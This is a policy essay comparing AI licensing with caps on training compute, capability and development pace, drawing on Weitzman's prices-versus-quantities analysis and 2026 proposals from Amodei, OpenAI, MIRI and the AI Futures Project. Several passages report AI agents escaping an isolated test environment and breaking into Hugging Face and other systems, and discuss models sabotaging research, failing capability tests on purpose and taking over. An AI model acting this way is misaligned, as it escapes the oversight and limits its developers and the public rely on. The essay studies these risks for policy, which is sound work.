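There are good reasons to withhold such a power. Companies could not know in advance whether they would get a licence, and officials could favour their friends, a danger that also worries opponents of licensing. The export controls on Mythos and Fable showed how far loosely defined powers can reach, even though officials were not trying to limit the number of models. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that the same standard, applied to the whole industry, "would essentially halt all new model deployments".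 *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) describes a letter in which House members from both parties asked whether rival companies should expect similar treatment.

A regulator could instead tighten the standard for everyone as the number of models grew. If it accepted a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe from each of five models, it could require one in 2,000 once there were ten. Such a rule would in effect cap total risk, but the regulator would have to apply each new standard to existing models too, and to measure risk far more precisely than anyone can today. Under both *Certified Safe* and *Frontier AI Regulation*, regulators would update their requirements to keep up with the technology, but neither paper proposes counting the models already in use.

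Some politicians would write a limit on AI ability into law. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a bill that would permanently ban systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could overpower humanity. It would also pause development of other advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, after which companies would need approval to deploy them. Licensing would then apply only to systems below the fixed limit. The bill had little chance of passing in that Congress.

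Amodei does not regard licensing as a permanent answer. In his June essay he wrote that the most powerful systems might soon look less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and that governments might then need more aggressive measures. In another essay, published on 12 September, he called for AI capabilities to advance more slowly, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him.

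## The case for limits on total compute, capability or pace

By the autumn of 2026, some supporters of licensing had decided that it would not be enough alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained his September call for slower progress by arguing that safety work needs time to catch up. He thought calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

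Others want to go much further. They disagree about whether to limit model size, model abilities, the speed of progress or the compute that companies use for research, but their reasons for wanting a limit overlap a good deal.

### Why careful companies might not be enough

According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in late July that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The attack hurt nobody and did little damage. Amodei worries about what more capable agents could do if they behaved as badly, and thinks that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

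If harm rises that steeply with ability, a constant failure rate gives little protection. A one-in-1,000 chance of an incident is an expected loss of $1,000 if the incident costs $1 million, but $300 million if it costs $300 billion. A licensing standard would have to become 300,000 times stricter to keep the expected loss from rising.

Amodei's figures are a forecast, and nobody has measured how harm grows with capability. There is better evidence that capability is growing faster. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

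Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, worry most about irreversible harm. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. They think humanity would probably survive wars, engineered diseases or mass unemployment that AI helped to cause, but that a superintelligence could permanently take power from people. Other industries improve their safety rules after accidents, but that method fails if nobody can recover from the first serious accident, and Scher's group expects the hardest problems of control to appear only in superintelligent systems.

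A company can also follow every rule and still add to the danger from other models. Its approved model can help its staff build a stronger one, and competitors can steal the model or distil from it. Its success also gives them a reason to hurry. A company that stops alone loses ground while the others continue. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, and its *People must remain in control of the future* describes the "real competitive cost" of pausing without knowing whether other companies held themselves to similar standards. A licensing agency that judges one application at a time would probably miss these effects.

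Some researchers also doubt that an agency could judge license applications correctly. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. Companies might therefore continue to take dangerous risks with official approval. Officials could enforce a limit on compute without deciding whether a particular model is dangerous. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, adds that such a limit would apply equally to every frontier company, so a government could not easily use it to punish one it disliked.

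### When to limit a quantity instead of setting a price

The economist Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) analyzes when a government should fix the amount of an activity and when it should set a price, such as a tax, and let companies choose the amount. If the government knew everything, either method would produce the best result. In practice it does not know how much the activity is worth to the companies. If they value it more than the government expected, they will do too much of it under a tax and too little under a cap, where a slightly higher amount would have been worth the extra harm.

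Whether a tax or a cap works better depends on how quickly the harm from one more unit of activity rises as activity grows (*b*) and how quickly the companies' gain from one more unit falls (*c*). If both change in a straight line, the tax misses the best amount of activity by *b*/*c* times as much as the cap does, and the loss to society grows with the square of the miss. The loss under the tax is therefore nine times as large as under the cap when harm rises three times as fast as the gain falls, and the loss under the cap is nine times as large when harm rises only a third as fast.

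Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a cap is σ²(*c* − *b*) / 2*c*², where σ² measures how unsure the government is about the companies' gains. The result is negative whenever *b* is larger than *c*, so steep harm favours the cap.

Entry licensing resembles a tax in that its tests and safeguards make each model more expensive but leave companies to decide how many models to build and how much to use them. If AI turns out to be more profitable than the regulator expected, companies will build and use more of it. If there is some level of capability or research beyond which people lose control, even a small excess would do great harm. Weitzman was not writing about licences, but in that case his result supports a fixed limit.

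The result does not help a government decide where that level is, and the government must be able to limit whatever causes the harm. For AI that may be capability, but compute is easier for officials to count. Other harms, such as fraud, probably rise more gradually with use, so a tax or a safety standard may work better for them than a cap. The losses from restricting companies may also rise steeply. If a small reduction in computing delayed a cure for a common disease, a cap set slightly too low would do serious harm.

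### Ceilings on a single training run

Scher and colleagues propose an international agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act requires notification. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴, both exceed that limit. Developers would need approval and monitoring for a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, but could train anything smaller without approval. People could keep using existing models.

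The proposal sets a low ceiling on training compute because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and it treats setting the ceiling too high as a much worse mistake than setting it too low. It would also ban keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, by rough arithmetic, would need a year or two at full speed to perform 10²⁴ operations.

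In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a training ceiling a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ operations, and a second limit of 10²⁰ operations per second on how fast a system may run. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, propose ceilings on single training runs that fall within the range set by the other two proposals.

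These limits cap the size of each training run, so a company with enough chips for one run of 10²⁷ operations could still carry out a thousand runs of 10²⁴. That may be acceptable if the main danger is one extremely capable system, because a thousand small models would probably not match one large model. The limits are less reassuring if many weaker systems can do serious harm together. The Hugging Face attackers were a swarm of agents. A limit on training also does not restrict how many copies of a finished model a company may run.

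A fixed ceiling also becomes weaker over time, just as a licensing threshold does, because developers learn to get more from the same compute. At the rate *Certified Safe* reports, a run of 10²⁴ operations four years from now would produce a model as good as one that takes about 6 × 10²⁵ today. Scher's group expects this, so its agreement would also restrict research into better training methods. Enforcing those restrictions would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers and would be much harder than counting chips. But without the restrictions, the ceiling would allow more capable models every year.

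### Limits on how capable AI may become

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would limit AI capability directly. It defines superintelligence more broadly than most writers do, covering any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the overthrow of the US government.

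The first part, taken literally, might already apply to models on sale. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI is passing human ability "in domain after domain". A court or the new federal agency would have to decide what counts as a "broad range", and a great deal of money would depend on the decision.

The penalties resemble those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence. Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in January unless Congress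 passes it first.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit that would move, with developers agreeing not to pass certain levels of ability until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* explains that he would measure ability partly by "perplexity", which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text (lower is better). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's scores, on a logarithmic scale, have fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, but that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date.

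Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal. They want to limit how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, even if developers can make it do what they intend, because people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman added on X that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

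Under the licensing schemes, a model that meets the safety standard gets approval, but Altman and Brockman's principle would require developers to hold back even a model that behaved perfectly if it was too far ahead of people. Their proposal is still very vague. *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, published by the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI, notes that they did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. They also rely on an agreement between companies, whereas Amodei wants a law.

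A limit on capability does not restrict how many models or copies can exist below it. This may not matter much if harm rises suddenly at a certain level of capability, because the limit would keep out the systems that do most of the harm. But it would not restrict a growing number of hacking tools that each fall below the limit.

### Waiting periods

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he wants democracies to build powerful AI before authoritarian states do, expects great benefits from it and thinks companies can build it safely. On 30 November he proposed what he called a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI models to build better ones.

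*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the central proposal. After training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. Its staff may still use the new model for safety and security work during that time, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Parekh adds that Amodei calls the company's steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved more people into security work and, The Straits Times reports, found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

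Requiring companies to wait 60 days before a new model can work on its successor would probably delay the most capable systems by more than 60 days, but by months rather than years. During the wait, the previous model would continue that work. It is only slightly worse, so the company would lose a little time with each new model it trains. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that the rule would delay superintelligence by about four months, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

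Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, got similar results, but he used his group's own modelling, so the two estimates are not independent. He also assumed, generously, that companies would apply the wait to every small improvement. Amodei's rule would cover only models with "significantly greater" abilities, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps. In September Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, his waiting period would provide about a third of a year.

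Critics think the proposal is too weak. Common Dreams quotes Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, as saying that nothing in it would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI liked many of the ideas but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them. He said the one federal bill the company had supported would limit the government's power to block dangerous models. Sanders compared the situation to a car racing towards a cliff and said the driver should brake, not just ease off the accelerator.

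In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested a longer wait, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. A company would then probably sell a model to the public before using it to build new ones, which would give outsiders time to discover its abilities. The wait would also delay when a model could sabotage research or secretly shape its successor. Like Amodei's version, it would not limit how many models or copies companies could run.

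### Limits on how companies use their chips

The same August proposal would require each frontier company to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. In a stricter version, companies would have to use all of their compute for customers, which would amount to a pause.

Companies could try to get around this by calling ordinary research "safety research". The group would therefore make them publish the results and nearly all the code from the safety share, so a company that used it to develop better models would be paying for work that also helped its competitors. But companies might then keep their best methods out of the safety work to avoid revealing them, so the group suggests starting with a safety share of about 5% and raising it if the rule works. Companies would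 also have to promise not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside, since their work for customers could otherwise serve as research.

Larsen and Dean published a later, simpler version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, on the AI Futures Project's blog on 18 November 2026. It would limit research that makes models more capable to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027. They illustrate the general idea with an imaginary company that cuts such research from 66% of its compute to 20%. The share for customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for safeguards against misuse rises from 4% to 11%.

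They estimate that the 15% cap would delay the "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress driven by AI systems doing AI research) by a year. They consider this "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to arrange something more durable.

| Proposal | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- |
| Six-week postponement of one pre-training run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
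| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day waiting period | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | 1 year to the intelligence explosion |

All these figures come from the AI Futures Project or its model, and Lifland says his own are highly uncertain. They are more useful for comparing the proposals than for predicting dates.

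In August the group recommended starting with the simplest rules, such as a pause, and then moving to shares of compute or a long wait. It thought the ideal rule would limit the risk each company could create, to about 1% a month in one example, but it put that last because governments would need more time to prepare and might enforce it badly. It also noted that fixed shares of compute provide most of their extra time early, when models are less capable, even though time becomes more valuable as models get more dangerous. In December Lifland nevertheless preferred compute caps to having officials block models that reach certain abilities without better safeguards, because he thinks arguments over individual models are unavoidable while risk assessment is so poor.

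Limiting the share of compute used for research also doesn't limit the total. If the company in Larsen and Dean's example acquired 3.3 times as many chips, 20% of its compute would equal 66% of what it had before. New companies would add more research compute. With that many chips, the company would also run models for customers on almost nine times as much compute as before, which might increase misuse even as it reduced the danger of losing control.

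### Which proposals limit a total

| Kind of proposal | What it limits | What it leaves free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ceiling of 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations | The size of one training run | The number of runs and the number of copies |
| Ban on superintelligence, or limits relative to people | The ability of any one system | The number of systems below the limit |
| Waiting period of 14 to 90 days | How soon a new model can help build the next | The number of models, their size and their eventual ability |
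| 15% cap on capabilities research | Each company's share of compute for that work | The number of chips and companies, and use by customers |
| Ban on building new data centres | Growth in the buildings that house chips | Existing data centres and better chips inside them |

Most of these proposals would not be aggregate caps. Bans are a partial exception, because a limit of zero for each company is also a limit of zero for all of them together. If every company obeyed a ban on superintelligence, for example, no superintelligent systems would be built. The rule that companies must spend all their compute on customers would likewise reduce frontier research compute to zero for every company it covered. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations but allow any number of approved runs below that.

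Sanders came closest to limiting total compute in a separate bill. *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which he introduced on 25 March, would halt this construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. This would restrict the space for chips nationwide, but owners of existing data centres could still replace old chips with faster ones, and companies could build abroad. Larsen and Dean's 15% cap is a share of each company's own compute. It could also become an aggregate cap if the government applied it to a fixed amount, such as the total compute that all frontier companies had in January 2027, and divided that amount among them.

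A national limit also cannot control the world total. Scher's group estimates that a pause in the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore require an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project argues that a domestic limit would still slow Chinese companies somewhat, because the American models they could copy or steal would be less advanced. This is plausible if they depend heavily on American work, but the effect would shrink as their own research improved.

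### Would idle chips cause a sudden jump?

Critics of pauses often warn about an "overhang", a stock of unused chips that companies could put to work all at once when the limit ended. Suppose a ceiling held training runs to 10²⁴ operations for five years while the world's supply of chips doubled every year. There would then be 32 times as many chips, and the first runs after the ceiling could be far larger than those under it. Companies might skip several generations of models and reach dangerous abilities with little chance to test anything in between.

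One reply is that the chips need not be idle, because under the AI Futures Project's shares, companies would use the freed compute to serve paying customers and study safety. A company could not save up five years of computing for later, but it would still have the chips and could switch them back to research the day the limit ended. The company in Larsen and Dean's example would more than triple its research compute overnight. Companies might also have used profits from customers to buy more chips by then. The AI Futures Project admits that even under a full pause, companies could prepare data for later training, and human engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

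A government could reduce the jump by ending the limit in stages. The AI Futures Project proposes adjusting the shares as officials measure how fast models are improving, and OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each new threshold. Limits on research would also help, because developers would have fewer new training methods to apply when the limit rose. All these measures depend on someone remaining in control of the process. If a court struck down the law or a major country left the agreement, companies could put all their chips into training at once.

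The overhang objection is therefore strongest against a long cap on training that lets the supply of chips keep growing. It is weak against a waiting period of 60 or 90 days, which delays only the newest model while companies continue their research, so no large overhang builds up.

A limit might be worth having even if AI capability jumped once it ended, provided researchers used the time well. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong, so he expects even a year or two of study to help a great deal. Scher's group expects the hardest problems to appear only in more powerful systems, so lessons from today's models might not carry over. This is one reason the group wants a halt that could last decades.

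## The case against both licences and caps

Licences and caps work only if a government can control who builds powerful models, or how much they build. A third group of writers thinks governments could not maintain that control for long and would do damage by trying. Its best-known members are the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they describe AI as a transformative but "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet.

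### Too many developers to police

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people who want to misuse AI will not apply for a licence. The government therefore has to find unlicensed training runs, probably by monitoring data centres for customers who use a lot of computing. But the amount of computing a dangerous model needs keeps falling. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing needed to train an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. Falcon, one of the best open models when they wrote, took 384 chips running for 60 days. They put the cost at under $1 million, which fits the lowest rental price they quote. At the highest price it would be about $2.3 million, which many organisations could still afford.

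Supporters of licensing reply that licences need apply only above a high threshold, where few companies operate. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that this might be easier to enforce, but say it would work for a few years at most before too many people could afford to train models that capable.

By 2026 they were arguing that other countries could match the best AI models within months. *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, another of their essays for the Knight Institute, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Governments could slow the spread of the bomb because it requires enriched uranium, and even that took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation. AI has no such physical bottleneck, they argue. A government determined to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to restrict open-weight models, then perhaps ordinary paid access,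 and might end up controlling what researchers can publish.

In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation. They acknowledge that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they expect highly capable models to remain widely available and want society's ability to withstand harm to become central to AI policy.

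The uranium comparison is fair for companies that follow the leaders, because they can copy published methods and learn from open models. It is less fair for the first company to reach a new level of ability, because that company needs an enormous number of advanced chips. Controlling the leaders for a few months will not keep a hacking tool from criminals for long, but it might matter more if the main danger is the first system that nobody can control.

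Stephen Casper, who co-wrote a Harvard Kennedy School study of AI-assisted terrorism, predicts in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that a major attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He thinks developers can make closed models very secure by combining safety training, filters and user monitoring. A licence could force careless companies to do this, but it could not protect an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) points out that small models and hidden models are even harder to control through compute.

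### Which models would need a licence?

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford doubt that regulators could write good licensing criteria. They studied disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and found technical and practical obstacles to all four.

Crash tests for cars work because engineers know what real crashes look like and can reproduce them. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know everything people will use it for, so testers don't know exactly which situations to reproduce. Small models keep catching up with larger ones, so a compute threshold can miss capable models. Tests of ability might be more accurate, but a company can make a strong model fail them, and a weak model can score well because its training data included the test questions.

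Companies also update their models often, and each update can change the risks. The regulator would have to decide which changes required a new licence. By October 2022, the FDA had approved more than 500 narrow-purpose medical devices that use AI, but it was still exploring how far a device could change under its original approval. The agency's median review time for a standard new drug was 10.1 months in 2018, and a frontier model could be out of date after a review that long.

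Guha's group also warns that licensing may target the wrong thing. They found a chatbot's advice on starting a pandemic substantially similar to what they could find on Wikipedia. Models have become far more capable in the several years since that comparison. But an attacker still needs materials and a laboratory, and governments can regulate those whatever model the attacker used.

The AI Futures Project treats the difficulty of judging models as a reason to cap compute. Guha's group favours collecting accident reports, overseeing outside auditors and not creating a single agency for all AI.

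### Would licences protect the leading companies?

Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and telecoms, from 2013 to 2017. In *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), for the Brookings Institution, he calls a licence "an act of exclusion". Broadcasters originally accepted duties such as promoting a diversity of voices in return for their licences. Over the years the industry got many of those duties weakened or removed, but kept the protection from competitors. Wheeler fears that AI companies would do the same with their licences.

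He also doubts that they would keep others out. While he was at the FCC, it shut down a pirate radio station in Brooklyn that consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter hidden in an attic. He expects "pirate AI" to be just as easy, because anyone can download an open model and modify it.

The broadcasting comparison overstates the problem in one respect. Two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place, so a broadcasting licence shuts others out by design, but the usual kind of AI licence would go to every company that met the standard. Large companies would still have an advantage, because they can more easily afford the lawyers, tests and security that a licence requires.

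The accusation that AI companies want rules for their own benefit became much more prominent in September 2026. Amodei's essay on slowing AI development also asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that competitors could discuss safety. A few days later Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, said companies that wanted both new regulations and an exemption were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian company Cohere, accused Silicon Valley's leading firms of trying to shape the rules. Some antitrust experts said existing law already lets companies cooperate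 to prevent a catastrophe.

This suspicion applies to caps at least as much as to licences. An agreement among competitors to produce less usually creates a cartel and raises prices. If Congress imposed the cap, companies would not need a private agreement, but they would still lobby over who got how much.

Ferguson thinks there is healthy competition between model developers that could be lost. In August he called their rivalry "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He was more worried about monopolies in chips, energy and construction.

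A rule can make AI safer and also help the firms that asked for it, so the companies' motives don't settle whether it would reduce risk. Rules can also exempt small developers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes laws that cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. A start-up would then face no extra costs until it grew, but the law would miss a small company with a cheap, dangerous model, as Anthropic's framework would. Lowering the threshold would close that gap but bring back the barrier to entry.

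Kapoor and Narayanan argue that concentration creates its own dangers. If thousands of apps run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit all of them. If many employers use the same hiring tool, they may all reject the same applicant. A few companies could also influence what people discuss and believe, and gain more power over AI policy. Konwinski (2026) adds in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that fields such as aviation and medicine became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He wants a shared research centre where outside scientists can work on frontier models.

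These concerns are reasonable, but nobody in this debate has weighed them against the danger of having more developers, any of whom might make a catastrophic mistake. Having fewer developers probably makes some accidents less likely and causes others to affect more people at once.

### Officials who can punish or favour a company

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow all legal military uses of its models. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #156 Part 1* that officials had threatened to cancel the company's contract and call it a "supply chain risk", a label they had given the Chinese company Huawei. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, the president and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the designation on 27 February. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the designation as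 an example of the control over AI that they fear. An official who could refuse a licence could put similar pressure on any developer at any time.

Yet the government did this without a licensing law, and it later imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable without one. A law that set out the standard, the deadline and the reasons for refusal might restrain officials more than the powers they already use. An opinion article on Common Dreams that calls for mandatory licences also says no administration should be able to use a licence to extract favours, such as unrestricted military access to a model.

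Kapoor and Narayanan also point to the government's mistakes with earlier technologies. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions online. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and policy changes later undid those restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking.

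Defenders of licensing can take comfort that the courts helped to correct that mistake. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect American courts to allow a licensing system for AI models if Congress clearly authorises it, and think its procedures would give developers enough legal protection. They also discuss a researcher named Bernstein, who sued over having to get a licence to publish his encryption software. A federal district court agreed with him that software could be speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court, so the law remains unsettled.

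Mark and Scher worry that ordinary agency procedures may be too slow for AI. Appeals have the same problem, because a developer's model may be obsolete by the time it wins its case a year later. Courts also need a decision to review. When officials merely asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the company had no formal refusal to appeal.

### Resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan's main alternative is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, software companies fixed flaws faster, improved browsers and paid people who reported weaknesses, and governments did not ration computers. Automatic tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did because they had better access to their own systems.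 Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

They want AI tools to test the defences of schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, many of which cannot afford security experts. Against biological weapons, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI.

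Resilience reduces the share of attacks that succeed and the damage from each one, but it does not bound total risk. If defences stop 99 of every 100 attacks, 1,000 attacks lead to 10 successes and 100,000 lead to 1,000. However, the defences also work against stolen, foreign and unlicensed models, which a domestic licence or cap does not reach. Screening DNA orders could come closest to setting a limit, provided every supplier took part, because an attacker needs the DNA however many models exist. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) expects that damaging incidents may become a lasting feature of life with AI. He judges success by how much of AI's benefit remains after subtracting the losses they cause.

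Governments have not done much of this work. Kapoor and Narayanan blame slow procedures and the number of agencies that would have to cooperate. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* blames the focus on restricting access, which it says leaves cyber defence underfunded. But the two approaches need not compete. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves think testing models before release could help by giving defenders time to prepare.

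Resilience is weakest as a defence against loss of control. Better software security might slow a rogue AI system, but Mark and Scher think resilience may be impossible against a system more intelligent than people. Anyone who expects such a system soon has little reason to rely on recovering afterwards.

### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, without requiring it to get permission in advance. Kolt (2024) observes that organisations building AI are unlikely to bear the full cost of the harm it does to society, and making them pay would give them a reason to be careful.

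The effect of liability on total risk depends on the rule. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it was careless, so a careful company has little reason to run fewer copies of its model. Under strict liability, it pays for all the harm its models cause, so running more copies costs more. Strict liability can therefore reduce both the risk per copy and the number of copies. Like a tax, it discourages activity but does not set a maximum.

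Liability also works only when the company can pay. Shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, so a company has less reason to worry about damage that exceeds its assets. The Common Dreams article argues that insurance and compensation funds assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards, which is impossible if the harm is human extinction. Its proposed licence would include compulsory insurance, which could help with large losses that money can repair. But requiring a company to prove it is insured before it may operate is itself a kind of licence.

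### Rules on use

Wheeler wants rules on conduct that apply to everyone who offers AI, whatever the size of the model. Fraud and discrimination are already illegal with or without AI. For newer harms, he would have a specialised agency set standards for a product's effects and leave its design to the maker. He compares this with how the FCC regulated Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off a weak radio signal. The signal had to meet the FCC's standards, but the agency did not tell the manufacturer how to build the toy.

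Such rules set standards for each product, so they do not limit how many products there are or how much people use them. Banning a use completely does limit the total, but only among people who obey the ban, and the most dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, are already crimes.

The FTC can enforce consumer law without a licensing system. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, reported that the FTC was investigating AI companies the day after several of them signed the White House Accord.

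Rules on use are harder to apply when nobody chose the harmful use. According to the Harvard Gazette, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of company and government systems in the United States and Australia in 2026. If no customer told an agent to break in, its developer is the obvious party to hold responsible. A regulator would then have to decide what the developer should have done before letting the agent run, a question that licensing is meant to settle in advance.

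## Does a limit on each licensee limit the sum?

Risk per unit times exposure can be added up company by company. Suppose company 1 runs its models for *x*₁ months and causes an expected harm of *r*₁ in each month, company 2 runs its models for *x*₂ months at *r*₂, and so on. The total is

*H* = *r*₁*x*₁ + *r*₂*x*₂ + …

A licensing standard sets a maximum, *R*, for every company's *r*. If everyone complies, the total cannot exceed *R* × *X*, where *X* is the companies' combined months of operation. Entry licensing does not limit *X*, so *R* × *X* has no maximum, however strict the standard is.

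Total risk falls only if risk per unit of exposure falls faster than exposure grows. If exposure triples, risk per unit has to fall by more than two thirds. US road deaths rose between 1949 and 1972 because mileage tripled while the death rate per mile fell by far less than two thirds.

The exception is a standard so strict that no model of a certain kind can meet it, because *R* × *X* is then zero for that kind.

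### How fast exposure is growing

One way to measure exposure is to count models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models developers will have released above certain amounts of training compute. Kumar and Manning projected the world's total AI compute, which grows about fourfold a year in their median case. They assumed that 40% of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this share between large and small models in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023.

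The table shows their median forecast, with the range they considered 90% likely in brackets.

| By the end of | Models above 10²⁵ operations | Models above 10²⁶ operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

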